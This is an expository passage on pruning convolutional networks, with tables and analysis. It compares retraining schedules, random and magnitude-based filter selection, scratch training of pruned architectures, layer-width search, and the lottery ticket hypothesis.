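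The random version of each published method scored filters with random numbers, kept the same number of filters in every layer as the original method, and retrained for the same number of epochs. On ImageNet, the published methods were l1-norm pruning for ResNet-34 and Taylor pruning for ResNet-50. Taylor pruning estimates how much the error would change if a filter were removed. Both methods originally retrained at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, for 20 and 25 epochs respectively, while the cyclic schedule peaked at 0.01.

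Le and Hua report the two careful methods' results with the cyclic schedule elsewhere in the paper, so readers can compare all three combinations. The unpruned networks score 73.30% and 76.15%.

| Network and share of weights removed | Careful choice, fixed rate | Careful choice, cyclic rate | Random choice, cyclic rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34, 2% | 72.96 | 73.44 | 73.47 |
| ResNet-34, 11% | 72.50 | 73.14 | 73.05 |
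| ResNet-50, 30% | 75.48 | 75.67 | 75.54 |
| ResNet-50, 45% | 74.50 | 75.22 | 74.91 |

Random filter pruning with the cyclic schedule gave higher accuracy than careful filter selection with the old schedule in every row of the table, but not in every comparison. When only 11% of ResNet-50's weights were removed, Taylor pruning with the old schedule reached 76.43% accuracy, while random pruning with the cyclic schedule reached 75.93%.

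On CIFAR-10, Le and Hua compared random selection with HRankPlus, which removes filters whose outputs carry little information, as measured by matrix rank. Random selection did better on three of the four networks, by at most 0.14 points. It had a second advantage in this comparison because Le and Hua also weakened the penalty on large weights. They had found that the original setting made the networks hard to train after a restart.

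The last two columns of the table use the same retraining. Between them, careful selection leads by 0.1 to 0.3 points in three rows and trails by 0.03 in the other. The ResNet-50 figures come from single runs, so the smaller leads may be noise. Results are clearer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40 epochs of retraining. Random selection with the cyclic schedule consistently beat the l1-norm with fine-tuning, but the l1-norm did better when both used the same schedule.

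The second result shows that random filters are not as good as carefully chosen ones for these networks, at least on the CIFAR datasets, although the first result alone might suggest that they are. Choosing filters by l1-norm preserves something useful that retraining does not fully replace, but the benefit is small. In the ImageNet table, changing the schedule for the same filters gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points, while changing the filters under the same schedule gained at most 0.3.

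Many published comparisons between pruning rules are therefore weak evidence about the rules themselves. GAL, which uses adversarial training to learn which structures to remove, had a published ImageNet accuracy of 71.95% for a ResNet-50 with 17% of its weights removed. Le and Hua reached 75.26% at about the same size and with the same number of epochs by pruning with the plain l1-norm and retraining with the cyclic schedule.

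The result for random filters extends only partly to single weights. When Le and Hua removed single weights at random from a ResNet-56, retraining with the cyclic schedule gave good accuracy at low sparsity, but accuracy fell steeply as sparsity rose. A high peak learning rate also requires longer retraining. On ImageNet with a peak of 0.1, the cyclic schedule did worse than fine-tuning in short runs and better only in runs longer than about 45 epochs.

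### A better solution or a faster one

Le and Hua suggest that pruning leaves the network in a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves it although better settings exist elsewhere. A large learning rate would help the network escape. Two years later, Wang and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that a small learning rate leads towards an equally good solution, but researchers stop retraining before the network reaches it.

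They call the ease of training a network its trainability, and measure it by trainability accuracy, the mean accuracy over the first N epochs of retraining:

T = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + … + Acc_N) / N

N is the length of the first stage of the learning-rate schedule. A network that recovers quickly has a high T even if a slower one ends up just as accurate. T depends on the learning rate as well as the network, so we can use it to compare the damage done to two networks only if both use the same schedule. Wang and colleagues found that a higher rate raised both T and the final accuracy. This alone is weak evidence for their explanation, because a higher rate would normally speed up learning in the early epochs whatever its effect on the final accuracy.

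A stronger test is to retrain slow-recovering networks for longer. One such test used the l1-norm to remove 95% of the filters in the first layer of every block of a ResNet-34, which cuts its computation by a factor of twelve. The dense network reaches 84.6% accuracy on the task, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Epochs before pruning | Initial rate after pruning | Epochs of retraining | Accuracy (%) |
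| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 90 | 60.7 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 300 | 70.8 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 1,515 | 78.2 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 30 | 75.2 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 90 | 79.6 |

After 30 epochs of retraining at the lowest learning rate, the network still appears badly damaged, but 1,485 more epochs raise its accuracy by 48 percentage points, to within 1.4 points of the best result. In another pair of runs, both pruned at epoch 60, retraining at a learning rate of 0.001 gave 70.5% accuracy, while 0.01 gave 77.8%. Another 180 epochs at 0.001 raised the lower result to 77.3%.

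Accuracy after a short run of fine-tuning is therefore only a lower limit on what a pruned network can regain. Damage reported as unrecoverable after heavy pruning may be unrecoverable only at the learning rate and training time used. Mittal and colleagues based their doubts about networks that had lost 90% of their filters on about one pass through ImageNet. Still, even the best pruned network in the table is five points below the dense one, and nothing in these runs suggests that more training would close that gap. All the runs also used the l1-norm, so they do not show that a network can recover as fully from random removal at 95%.

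Speed does not explain every case either. Le and Hua also tried retraining after soft filter pruning, which sets filters to zero during training but lets them grow back until the end. A ResNet-56 that had lost 40% of its filters this way scored 67.7% on CIFAR-100 without retraining and 67.6% after 200 epochs of fine-tuning at a small learning rate. Such networks typically stopped changing after about 20 epochs of fine-tuning, yet 50 epochs of the cyclic schedule brought this one to 68.8%. This case may differ because soft pruning leaves little damage to repair.

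The end of the learning-rate schedule may matter as much as its peak. In their 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained a lightly pruned ResNet-34 on ImageNet. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001, it reached 72.91% accuracy after 20 epochs and only 72.94% after 90. When the rate started at 0.001 and fell during the 90 epochs, accuracy rose to 73.88%. Starting at 0.01 instead gave the same accuracy, so in this network the whole gain came from lowering the rate. The cyclic schedule in the random-pruning experiments also ends far below 0.001, so those last small steps probably account for some of its advantage.

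The ResNet-34 with the lightest random pruning scored 73.47%, slightly more than the dense network's 73.30%. But it had received 20 more epochs of training, some at lower learning rates than any used to train the dense network. The dense network might also have improved with the same extra training.

### When during training a network recovers best

Most of these experiments prune a finished network. Researchers have also pruned networks partway through training to measure how well they recover, which they call pruning plasticity. They save copies of the network at different epochs, prune each copy, and train it for a fixed period, such as 30 epochs. They then subtract the copy's accuracy just before pruning from its accuracy after retraining. A result of zero or more means full recovery. Early copies score better on this measure because they have less accuracy to regain, so a second measure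 compares the retrained copy with the finished dense network. Recovery is generally best while the learning rate is still high and gets worse once the rate has dropped, especially after heavy pruning.

The ResNet-34 experiments by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. In one series, they used the same 120-epoch schedule throughout and changed only the epoch at which they pruned. With 95% of the filters removed, pruning at epoch 15 or 30 gave a final accuracy above 77%. Accuracy was 70.5% when they pruned at epoch 60, 65.0% at epoch 75, and 29.9% at epoch 90. With 10% removed, the timing made almost no difference, and all six results were between 83.6% and 84.2%.

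A network pruned late in training has fewer epochs left and a lower learning rate, so the series cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the network's age. In the table above, the network pruned at epoch 90 reached 75.2% in the same 30 epochs when it restarted at a learning rate of 0.01. Most of the apparent loss of plasticity therefore came from the low rate, and a well-trained network can still recover from heavy pruning if the learning rate is raised again.

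Networks also recover better if they can grow new connections to replace the removed ones. The review *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) describes DEEP R, an algorithm that keeps replacing weak connections with randomly chosen new ones. According to the review, sparse networks trained with such methods can be about as accurate as dense ones and take much less time to train. This differs from the recovery in the pruning experiments, where the mask stays fixed.

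### Matching the learning rate to the damage

If each round removes 20% of the weights and then retrains fully, a network that trains for 200 epochs needs 18 rounds, or 3,600 epochs of retraining, to reach 98% sparsity. Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, treat retraining as a case of the more general problem of how to train a network as well as possible in a fixed number of epochs. Earlier work on that problem had found that compressing the whole learning rate schedule into the available epochs works better than cutting it short, and that a linearly decreasing learning rate works best when there are few epochs. They report that such a schedule can shorten retraining drastically with little or no loss of accuracy.

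The starting rate remains to be chosen. If it is too low, the network cannot make up a large loss in the time available, and if it is too high, too little time is left for the small steps at the end. Zimmer and colleagues multiply the original peak rate by the larger of two numbers. One is the length of retraining as a fraction of the original training. The other measures how much pruning has changed the weights:

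d₁ = ‖W − Wᵖ‖ / (‖W‖ √s)

W is the weights before pruning, Wᵖ is the weights after pruning, s is the fraction removed in this round, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Magnitude pruning removes −0.1 and 0.3 from the earlier example's four weights (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.5), so d₁ = 0.316 / (0.995 × 0.707) ≈ 0.45. If the original peak learning rate was 0.1 and retraining is short, the learning rate for retraining starts at 0.045.

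Zimmer and colleagues designed the rule for magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and so keeps d₁ below 1. Random pruning removes large and small weights alike. At sparsity s, it removes on average a share s of the weights' sum of squares, so d₁ is about 1 in a large network at any sparsity. Under this rule, retraining a randomly pruned network should start at the full original learning rate, even after light pruning.

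## Trained weights or layer widths: what pruning passes on

Filter pruning leaves a network with some of the dense network's trained filters and a set number of filters in each layer, called the layer's width. Training the pruned network from scratch keeps only the widths. If accuracy doesn't suffer, the trained filters weren't necessary, which helps explain why a random selection of them works about as well as a careful one.

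Liu and colleagues ran this test on six methods for pruning filters or larger units (structured pruning) and one for pruning single weights. For structured pruning, they found little support for the common beliefs that training a large network first is the best way to get an accurate small one, and that the weights that survive pruning are essential to the small network's accuracy.

### Training filter-pruned networks from scratch

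Scratch-E ("E" for epochs) trains the small network for as many epochs as the dense one, 160 on CIFAR and 90 on ImageNet. Scratch-B ("B" for budget) trains it with about as much computation as the dense one used, and stretches the learning-rate schedule to match. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues never more than doubled the number of epochs, even when equal computation would have allowed more. The fine-tuned networks usually trained for another 40 epochs on CIFAR or 20 on ImageNet, at the lowest learning rate of the original training.

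The table shows accuracy in percent for two pruning methods. The first removes a preset share of the filters in each layer, starting with those that have the smallest l1-norms. The second, Network Slimming, uses the factor by which a normalization layer multiplies each channel. It penalises large factors during training, then removes the channels with the smallest factors in the whole network, so it also determines the layer widths.

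| Network and dataset | Pruning method | Unpruned | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16-A, CIFAR-10 | l1-norm | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-34-A, ImageNet | l1-norm | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| ResNet-34-B, ImageNet | l1-norm | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | Slimming, 50% of channels | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
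| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | Slimming, 60% of channels | 76.80 | 74.17 | 75.05 | 75.73 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | Slimming, 40% of channels | 73.82 | 73.35 | 73.24 | 73.19 |

Scratch-B matches or beats fine-tuning in nearly every comparison in the study, but most of the small networks are still slightly less accurate than the original dense network, whichever way they are trained.

Scratch-B's lead over fine-tuning grows when pruning is heavy. After Network Slimming removed 80% of the channels from a PreResNet-56, the pruned network reached 74.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fine-tuning and 88.7% with Scratch-B. Both are well below the dense network's 93.7%, but the inherited weights seem to hurt accuracy here. Liu and colleagues suggest that these weights can trap the small network in a bad local minimum.

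Scratch-E does worse than Scratch-B, and the difference matters most for VGG-16. Liu and colleagues compared scratch training with ThiNet's published results by how much accuracy each small network lost relative to its own dense network. ThiNet's fine-tuned VGG-Conv lost 1.23 points. The same architecture lost 2.75 points under Scratch-E and gained 0.21 under Scratch-B. Liu and colleagues describe VGG-Tiny, an extremely small network, as the only case where Scratch-E falls behind ThiNet, but their figures show Scratch-E behind on all three pruned versions of VGG-16.

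Networks that classify time series, such as sensor readings, show similar results. *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2026) pruned two architectures by 58% and 75% on average. The pruned networks were significantly less accurate than the unpruned ones after fine-tuning, but there was no statistically significant difference when the pruned networks were trained from scratch.

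None of these experiments chose the filters at random, but Venkatesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) did in *Out-of-the-box Channel Pruned Networks*. They removed the same share of channels from every layer of a plain convolutional network and two 20-layer ResNets, then retrained from either the inherited weights or new random ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks with new weights did as well or better at every level of compression. At least on small images, a randomly pruned network can therefore recover without using anything the surviving filters had learned. "Recovery" is then a slightly misleading word, because the network is learning the task again.

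### Why the result doesn't extend to single weights

Liu and colleagues limit their main claim to structured pruning because pruning individual weights gave a different result on ImageNet. They removed the smallest weights from the convolutional layers, then either fine-tuned the remaining weights or kept the mask and trained from new random values.

| Network and share of weights removed | Unpruned | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
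| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, 30% | 73.37 | 73.68 | 72.75 | 74.02 |
| VGG-16, 60% | 73.37 | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, 30% | 76.15 | 76.06 | 74.77 | 75.70 |
| ResNet-50, 60% | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

With 60% of its weights removed, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 is almost exactly as accurate as the dense network. The version trained from scratch is more than a percentage point worse, even with the longer budget. On the CIFAR datasets, Scratch-B generally matches fine-tuning up to about 80% sparsity. At 95%, the results depend on the network. A large VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 does slightly better from scratch, with 93.63% accuracy against 93.34% for fine-tuning, while a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reaches 72.57% from scratch and 73.67% with fine-tuning.

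Liu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: very sparse networks may be harder to train directly, ImageNet may be too large and complex, or unstructured pruning may change the distribution of the weights too much. ImageNet's difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because filter-pruned networks trained from scratch do well on it. High sparsity alone doesn't explain it either, since ResNet-50 already shows a small gap at 30% sparsity. On the third, they found that a fine-tuned sparse VGG-16 has almost no weights near zero, while the same network trained from scratch has many.

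Another difference is that removing filters leaves an ordinary, narrower network, and researchers have spent years finding initial weights and learning rates that suit such networks. Magnitude pruning of single weights leaves an irregular mask that marks where weights grew large in one training run. New random weights are unrelated to that mask. A poor spread of initial values doesn't seem to be the problem, because adjusting it to the number of weights left in each layer brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10, restoring the original initial values helped only when the learning rate was low.

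The same division appears in language models. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruning with training from scratch for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Models pruned by removing individual weights retained knowledge that extra training text alone did not reproduce. But a smaller dense model trained for longer could match a structurally pruned one. The paper concludes that structured pruning is worthwhile only when the amount of training text is the main constraint. It tested one base model and one body of training text, so other models could behave differently.

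### Two results in favour of inherited filters

Other studies of filter pruning came to the opposite conclusion. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* trained a VGG-16 with half the usual number of filters in every convolutional layer, which reached 61.9% on ImageNet. Pruning half the filters from a trained VGG-16 by l1-norm and fine-tuning gave about 67%, and random pruning did almost as well. A gap of five points would be strong evidence that the trained filters matter, since keeping even a random selection of them seems to raise accuracy by about that much.

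But 61.9% is a low score for a network of this size. ThiNet's VGG-Conv also has half the filters in the first ten layers, though it keeps the last three at full width. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it reached about 68.8% from scratch in 90 epochs and 71.7% with the longer training budget. The full-width layers may account for some of the difference, but training the half-width network too little is also a likely cause. The half-width network also differed slightly in size from the pruned networks, because all 13 of its convolutional layers were halved and the pruning experiments left two intact.

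A stronger case for inherited filters comes from Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*. Their method works in the opposite direction from ordinary pruning:

1. Take a trained network and empty its first layer.
2. Try each of the layer's original filters in turn, and add the one that most reduces the error on a small batch of images.
3. Repeat until the error is close to that of the original network.
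4. Do the same for the next layer, and fine-tune the whole network at the end.

They applied it to MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3-Small, compact networks designed for phones. The table compares fine-tuning the pruned network to training the same architecture from scratch under the Scratch-B rule. Computation is in millions of operations per image.

| Network | Computation before and after | Unpruned | Scratch-B | Fine-tuned |
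| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 314 to 220 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 314 to 170 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 64 to 49 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 65.8 |

Fine-tuning does better each time, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Ye and colleagues give two possible reasons for the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. The first is that a pruned ResNet-34 still performs more than two billion operations per image and may be large enough to train well from scratch, while the pruned MobileNets are at least nine times smaller. The second is that many earlier methods trained the large network with an extra penalty to encourage sparsity, then dropped the penalty during fine-tuning, so the inherited weights came from training with a different objective. The second reason could apply to Network Slimming, but it doesn't explain the ResNet-34 results, because l1-norm pruning starts from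 an ordinary trained network.

The fine-tuning also differed. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their MobileNets for 150 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell along a cosine curve. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet for only 20 epochs, at the lowest learning rate. The inherited weights had a much better chance of being useful in the MobileNet experiments.

Ye and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for pruning two-layer networks. Suppose the large network has enough varied neurons to fit its training data exactly, even after small changes to the correct answers. The training error of a subnetwork with n selected neurons is then at most a constant divided by n². For n neurons trained from scratch by gradient descent, the corresponding limit is a constant divided by n, plus a small extra term. Going from 10 neurons to 20 would therefore cut the first limit to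 a quarter but the second only to about half. In a simulation with a 1,000-neuron network, the errors fell at about these rates.

The theorem's n² rate also holds if the large network's weights are random and untrained. The benefit comes from having many neurons to choose from. The theorem is therefore a reason to start with a large network and select neurons carefully, which random pruning does not do. It does not show how much training the large network helps.

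In a further experiment, three versions of MobileNetV2 were each pruned to about 96 million operations. The full-size version reached 66.2% accuracy after pruning, while versions that started at 220 and 108 million operations reached 65.6% and 64.9%. Starting with a larger network helped, but the pruned networks could differ in both their weights and their layer widths, so the gain could have come from either or both.

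### How the budget and learning rate change the winner

Wang and colleagues suspected that Liu and colleagues had underestimated pruning by fine-tuning at too low a learning rate. Le and Hua's cyclic schedule improved lightly pruned ResNet-34 networks by about as much as Scratch-B outperformed fine-tuning for ResNet-34-A and ResNet-34-B, so the effect is large enough to matter. Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs instead of 40 and saw almost no improvement, but they kept the low learning rate.

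Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison under controlled conditions, with the same ResNet-34, dataset and l1-norm pruning as their retraining experiments. The dense network reached 84.6% after 120 epochs of training, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 30, 60, 90 and 105. Each figure in the table is an average over at least three runs.

| Training procedure | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
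| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network from scratch, 120 epochs | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Pruned at epoch 90, rate 0.0001, 30 more epochs | 82.5 | 79.7 | 74.9 | 49.2 | 29.9 |
| Pruned at epoch 30, rate 0.01, 90 more epochs | 84.0 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Pruned at epoch 30, rate back to 0.1, 90 more epochs | 85.4 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| Pruned earlier to equalise computation, rate back to 0.1, 90 more epochs | 85.1 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 |

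The first four rows each use 120 epochs in total. At 50% pruning, training from scratch beats late pruning with a low learning rate by 3.2 points but trails early pruning with a high learning rate by 2.6 points. Whether inherited weights appear to help therefore depends on which comparison is run.

The pruned runs used more computation than the scratch runs over the same number of epochs, because their first 30 epochs trained the larger network. The last row corrects for this by shortening the dense phase. At 50% pruning, the dense network needs 1.93 times as much computation per epoch as the small one, so it trains for only 30 / 1.93, or about 16 epochs. Pruning still leads by two points. At 90% the two approaches are level, and at 95% scratch training leads by 0.9 points, although its results vary by about that much from run to run.

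The result at 95% pruning is weak evidence about whether trained weights are useful. The dense network needs 12 times as much computation per epoch as the small one, so it trains for only two and a half epochs before pruning. The small network inherits very little training, and then has 90 epochs to learn the task instead of 120. Scratch-B instead equalises computation by training the small network for longer. To match 30 dense epochs and 90 small ones at 95% pruning, it would allow 30 × 12 + 90, or about 450 epochs. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

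In the other rows, raising the learning rate back to 0.1 makes the networks harder to compare. At 50%, the pruned network reaches 85.5% and beats the dense network, but neither the dense network nor the one trained from scratch had a second period at the high rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better schedule might also improve scratch training, and that tuning each method's schedule to beat the other could go on endlessly.

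The cleanest comparison uses one learning-rate schedule throughout and changes only the epoch at which pruning happens. With half the filters removed, pruning at epoch 15 gives 83.9% accuracy, one point more than training the smaller network from scratch. The two runs differ only in that the pruned network spent its first 15 epochs at full size. Pruning had a statistically significant lead only when between 30% and 70% of the filters were removed. Inherited weights seem to help a filter-pruned network by about a point, and 15 epochs of training before pruning are enough to provide that benefit.

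Pruning a trained network can still be worthwhile even when training the smaller network from scratch would eventually match the result. If someone has already published the large trained network, fine-tuning a pruned version takes much less computation than a full training run. Liu and colleagues mention this case, and also the case of a developer who needs the same network in several sizes and can prune one trained original to each size.

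### Whether pruning finds better layer widths

If trained weights contribute so little, a pruning method might still be useful for choosing layer widths. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing widths from Network Slimming with those from uniform pruning, which removes the same share of channels from every layer. They trained all the architectures from scratch so that inherited weights could not affect the results.

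On VGG networks, the pruned architectures were clearly better. They reached the same accuracy as uniformly pruned ones with a fifth of the parameters. When Network Slimming removed 60% of the channels from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the average widths over five runs were:

| Layers | Original widths | Widths after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 64, 64 | 39, 64 |
| 3–4 | 128, 128 | 128, 128 |
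| 5–7 | 256, 256, 256 | 255, 251, 226 |
| 8–10 | 512, 512, 512 | 217, 120, 63 |
| 11–13 | 512, 512, 512 | 48, 62, 89 |

Network Slimming leaves layers 2 to 6 almost whole but removes more than 90% of the channels in layer 11. The layer widths hardly varied between runs, which suggests that they reflect a real feature of the architecture. The pruned network has about 2.5 million convolutional weights, 34% of them in the last six layers. Uniform pruning that removed 60% of the channels from every layer would leave about 2.4 million, but 88% of them would be in the last six layers. VGG-16 has far more filters in its late layers than CIFAR-10 requires, and uniform pruning preserves that imbalance.

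On ResNets and DenseNets, automatic pruning often chose layer widths that worked no better than uniform ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the chosen widths being nearly uniform themselves. For example, when Network Slimming removed 60% of the channels from a PreResNet-164, it kept 35% of the channels in the first of the network's three stages and 40% in the last.

The explanation is less convincing for heavy pruning of individual weights. With 90% of the weights removed from a PreResNet-110, the first stage keeps 13% to 22% of the weights at each kernel position and the last stage only 3% to 6%. The paper calls this close to uniform too, although the densities differ by a factor of about four. The pruned networks still had no significant advantage, so even a fairly uneven distribution seems to have brought little benefit here.

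These results suggest that fully random pruning should hurt some networks more than others. It removes roughly the same fraction of each layer's weights, which may already suit a ResNet or DenseNet but wastes many parameters in the late layers of a VGG network.

### Reusing widths on other networks and datasets

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the widths reflect a general pattern or the details of one pruned network. They averaged the number of channels that Network Slimming left in each stage of VGG and used those averages as the widths of new networks. The new networks were about as accurate for their size as the pruned ones. Averages from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also worked for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. The transferred widths were sometimes slightly worse than widths found directly, but much better than those from uniform pruning.

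They did the same for single weights. For each stage, they measured how often magnitude pruning kept a weight at each of the nine positions in a 3-by-3 kernel, and used those frequencies to build new sparse networks. Again, the new networks roughly matched the pruned ones when both were trained from scratch. So for VGG on CIFAR, the exact connections that magnitude pruning chose added little beyond their average densities, at least when training starts from new weights.

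Venkatesan and colleagues searched for layer widths by randomly choosing what share of each layer's channels to keep, between 30% and 90%. They tried about 1,200 combinations per experiment on a 20-layer ResNet. At every compression level up to a factor of six, only a few combinations came close to the unpruned network's accuracy. Simple rules, such as pruning later layers more than earlier ones, usually made little difference, although on ResNets, pruning the early layers most was worse than pruning all layers equally.

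With 1,200 attempts, some combinations will score well by luck, so Venkatesan and colleagues tested the best ones on other datasets. The best widths for CIFAR-10 were also among the best for CIFAR-100, and vice versa. Both sets also did well on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Lucky results would not carry over like this, so good widths seem to depend more on the architecture than on the dataset.

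### Random search against designed methods

Li and colleagues tested whether a random search for widths could compete with methods designed for the purpose. They drew 100 sets of widths that met a target for computation, within two percentage points, and pruned the trained network to each. Since a freshly pruned network is too damaged to judge, they first made a quick repair. For each layer, they found the matrix X that minimises

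‖F_o − X F_p‖²

where F_p is the output of the pruned layer and F_o is the original output for the same channels. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the solution can merge into the layer's weights without making the network larger. They then fine-tuned the best five networks for five epochs and gave the best of those a full fine-tuning run.

The table compares the result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with those of published methods. FPGM removes filters that other filters could replace. Adapt-DCP keeps the channels that best help tell classes apart, and MetaPruning searches for layer widths with an evolutionary algorithm. The unpruned network's accuracy is 76.15%.

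| Method | Computation kept | Epochs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRank | 56% | 480 | 74.98 |
| Random search | 51% | 25 | 74.15 |
| Random search | 49% | 120 | 75.13 |
| MetaPruning | 49% | 160 | 75.40 |
| Adapt-DCP | 48% | 120 | 75.15 |
| FPGM | 47% | 90 | 74.83 |
| ThiNet | 44% | 87 | 72.03 |

With 120 epochs of fine-tuning, random search is within 0.3 points of the best designed method in the table and matches or beats the others, though some of those kept less computation. It is one point below the dense network. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs instead of 120 lowers its score by about a point, which is more than the difference between most of the methods.

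On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 found by random search reached 93.48% accuracy with about half the original computation. Li and colleagues write that it does no worse than any method they compare it with, but in their table a method called Hinge reached 93.69%. Hinge used 300 epochs, compared with 50 for random search, so longer training may explain the difference.

These results don't mean that any set of widths will do. The search never cut a layer much below the overall share of computation kept, which ruled out very narrow bottlenecks. Choosing the best of 100 candidates also matters, and accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates grew from 20 to 1,000, though by less each time. Li and colleagues' explanation is that small changes in width barely affect accuracy, so many combinations are nearly as good as the best one, and a random search only has to get close to one of them.

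Another version of the search discards the trained weights. It trains one network so that many narrower versions of it also work, uses these to compare widths, and then trains the chosen network from scratch for 90 epochs. A ResNet-18 found this way, with 70% of the original computation, reached 68.3% accuracy. Six versions that inherited trained weights and were fine-tuned for 25 epochs scored between 67.9% and 68.3%. For this network, inheriting weights saved training time but did not raise the final accuracy.

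MobileNetV2 allows a rough estimate of how much widths and weights each contribute, because several studies pruned it to about 70% of its original computation. Narrowing every layer equally gives 70.4% accuracy, according to published results that Ye and colleagues cite. The widths their method found give 70.8% when trained from scratch and 71.6% with the inherited weights. Li and colleagues' random search, which also inherits weights, gives 70.9%. So better widths added about 0.4 points and trained weights about 0.8, although the training schedules were not identical.

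On MobileNetV3-Small, the layer widths left by pruning did not help without the inherited weights. The pruned network that Ye and colleagues found reached 65.8% accuracy with those weights and 63.2% when trained from scratch. A uniformly narrowed version of the model, of about the same size, has a published accuracy of 65.4%.

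## Winning tickets and the role of the initial weights

After magnitude pruning removes individual weights, the sparse network often does worse when trained from new random weights than when training continues from its trained ones, especially on ImageNet. Frankle and Carbin instead reset the surviving weights to their original initial values. In small networks, the result trained as well as the dense network or better, while new random values in the same positions did worse. Both sets of values were random, so the original set must have been related to the mask in some way.

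### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin state their hypothesis by comparing two training runs. The first trains a dense network from random initial weights θ₀. Its loss on held-out validation images reaches a minimum at iteration j, when its test accuracy is a. The second run applies a fixed mask m and trains only the surviving weights, starting from m * θ₀. It reaches its own minimum at iteration j′ with accuracy a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that there is a mask for which:

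- j′ ≤ j, so the subnetwork learns at least as fast
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate
- m keeps far fewer weights than the dense network has

A subnetwork that meets all three conditions is a winning ticket.

The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists. It allows choosing the mask after training the dense network and gives no way to find it sooner. The interesting cases are the nontrivial sparsities, which are high enough that random masks fall short.

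### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin look for winning tickets with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

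After n rounds, the network keeps 0.8ⁿ of its weights: 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. In some networks, the pruning rate varies by layer. One-shot pruning removes all the unwanted weights in a single round. It also finds winning tickets, but iterative pruning finds smaller ones, probably because it ranks the weights again in each round, after the network has been trained without those already removed.

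The trained values affect only the choice of mask. Step 4 discards them, so the ticket consists of the mask and the initial values. Fifteen rounds mean training the network fifteen times before the final run, so the procedure saves no computation. It is meant to show that a sparse network could have learned the task from the start.

### Tickets, new weights and random masks

The smallest network in these experiments, LeNet, has three fully connected layers and 266,000 weights, and classifies MNIST digits. The winning ticket with 21% of LeNet's weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. At 13.5%, the ticket was just over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the dense network, and at 3.6% its accuracy was back to the dense network's level. Networks with the same masks but new initial weights learned more slowly the sparser they were, and their accuracy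 was already falling below the dense network's at 21%.

Frankle and Carbin also trained three networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Their best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 points more accurate than the dense networks at the point of lowest validation loss, and tickets stayed ahead until only about 2% of the weights remained. Two of these networks also became slightly more accurate when they were moderately pruned and given new initial weights, which Frankle and Carbin took to suggest that the mask alone may help. But in a separate comparison of accuracy at the end of training, random masks did about as well as the pruning masks with new weights in every convolutional network. Having fewer weights may therefore have helped more than having them in particular places. The pruning mask with new weights clearly beat a random one only in LeNet. Frankle and Carbin suggest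 this is because MNIST digits sit in the centre of the image, so connections to the edges are of little use.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) later measured all three options together at high sparsity. The table gives test accuracy in percent, on MNIST for LeNet and on CIFAR-10 for the other networks. "Warmup" means the learning rate rises gradually to the stated value at the start of training.

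| Network and learning rate | Weights kept | Dense | Mask, original initial weights | Mask, new initial weights | Random mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-20, warmup to 0.03 | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
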